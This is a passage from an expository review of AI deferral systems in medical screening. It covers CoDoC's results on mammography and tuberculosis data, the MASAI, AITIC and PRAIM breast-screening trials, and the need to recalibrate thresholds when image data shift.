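Most medical tests of deferral have used such older decisions. The best known is CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. It leaves an existing diagnostic model unchanged and uses only its confidence score. It estimates from past cases how well the model and the clinicians do at each score, smooths these estimates because cancers are rare, and defers at the scores where the clinicians do better. It therefore ranks cases by the clinicians' estimated advantage over the model.

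The main test used the mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. This procedure had a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 67.6 per cent and a specificity of 96.1 per cent. One version of CoDoC had a sensitivity of 68.3 per cent and a specificity of 96.9 per cent, and cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. False positives fell from 3.9 to 3.1 per cent of healthy women, a drop of about a fifth, although the abstract reports 25 per cent.

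Dvijotham and colleagues count a result as no worse if it is within 5 percentage points. That margin is very lenient for specificity, since it would allow the false positive rate to rise from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. Some of the samples were also small. On one American data set, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7 per cent and raised specificity from 84.5 to 90.9 per cent. But that test set had only about 30 cancers, so 96.7 per cent means that 29 out of 30 were detected, and the true sensitivity could be as low as 85 per cent.

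In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC raised the specificity of three of five commercial systems by 1.7 to 5 points but did not improve the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then fitted a very flexible rule directly to the test data for those two systems and still found almost no gain. The confidence score evidently did not identify patients whom the radiologists would diagnose more accurately. This check is useful before buying a deferral system because it helps show whether the rule was poorly trained or there was nothing to gain from deferring.

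All these results combine the model's scores with decisions that clinicians had made without CoDoC, and Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies. Trials of related systems in breast screening have since measured what happens when radiologists use the software.

| Study | Women | Who reads the mammogram | Cancer detection | False alarms | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 105,934, randomised | one radiologist or two, depending on AI risk score | sensitivity 80.5%, against 73.8% | specificity 98.5% in both groups | 44.3% lower |
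| AITIC, Spain | 31,301, both procedures for each | nobody if AI finds low risk, otherwise two radiologists | 7.3 per 1,000, against 6.3 | recalls 14.8% higher | 63.6% lower |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published MASAI's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women emerged in the group screened with AI, and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.18, just below the trial's limit of 1.20 for judging AI no worse. The workload figure comes from an earlier analysis of 80,033 women, summarised in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI tested how to allocate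 human effort more than whether a model can answer alone.

The Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), is closer to deferral because the software's decision was final for women at low risk. The trial also ran both procedures on every woman, which provided the comparison that is usually missing. The new procedure found more cancers but failed its test on recalls. In both trials, radiologists also had AI support when they read the images, so the results do not isolate the effect of choosing who reads which images. The detection rates also exclude any cancer that both Spanish procedures missed, so follow-up like MASAI's is important.

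Germany's PRAIM study of more than 460,000 women used something closer to a selective classifier. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software marked images as normal or suspicious when it was confident and made no prediction otherwise.

A guarantee from one period may not hold in the next. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and then ran it alongside normal care at 12 sites, without affecting patients. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the thresholds needed recalibration. A hospital can restore the intended deferral rate within days, because that takes only unlabelled images. Recertifying the system's error rate requires labels, and getting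 them for the past mammograms in this study took 39 months of follow-up.
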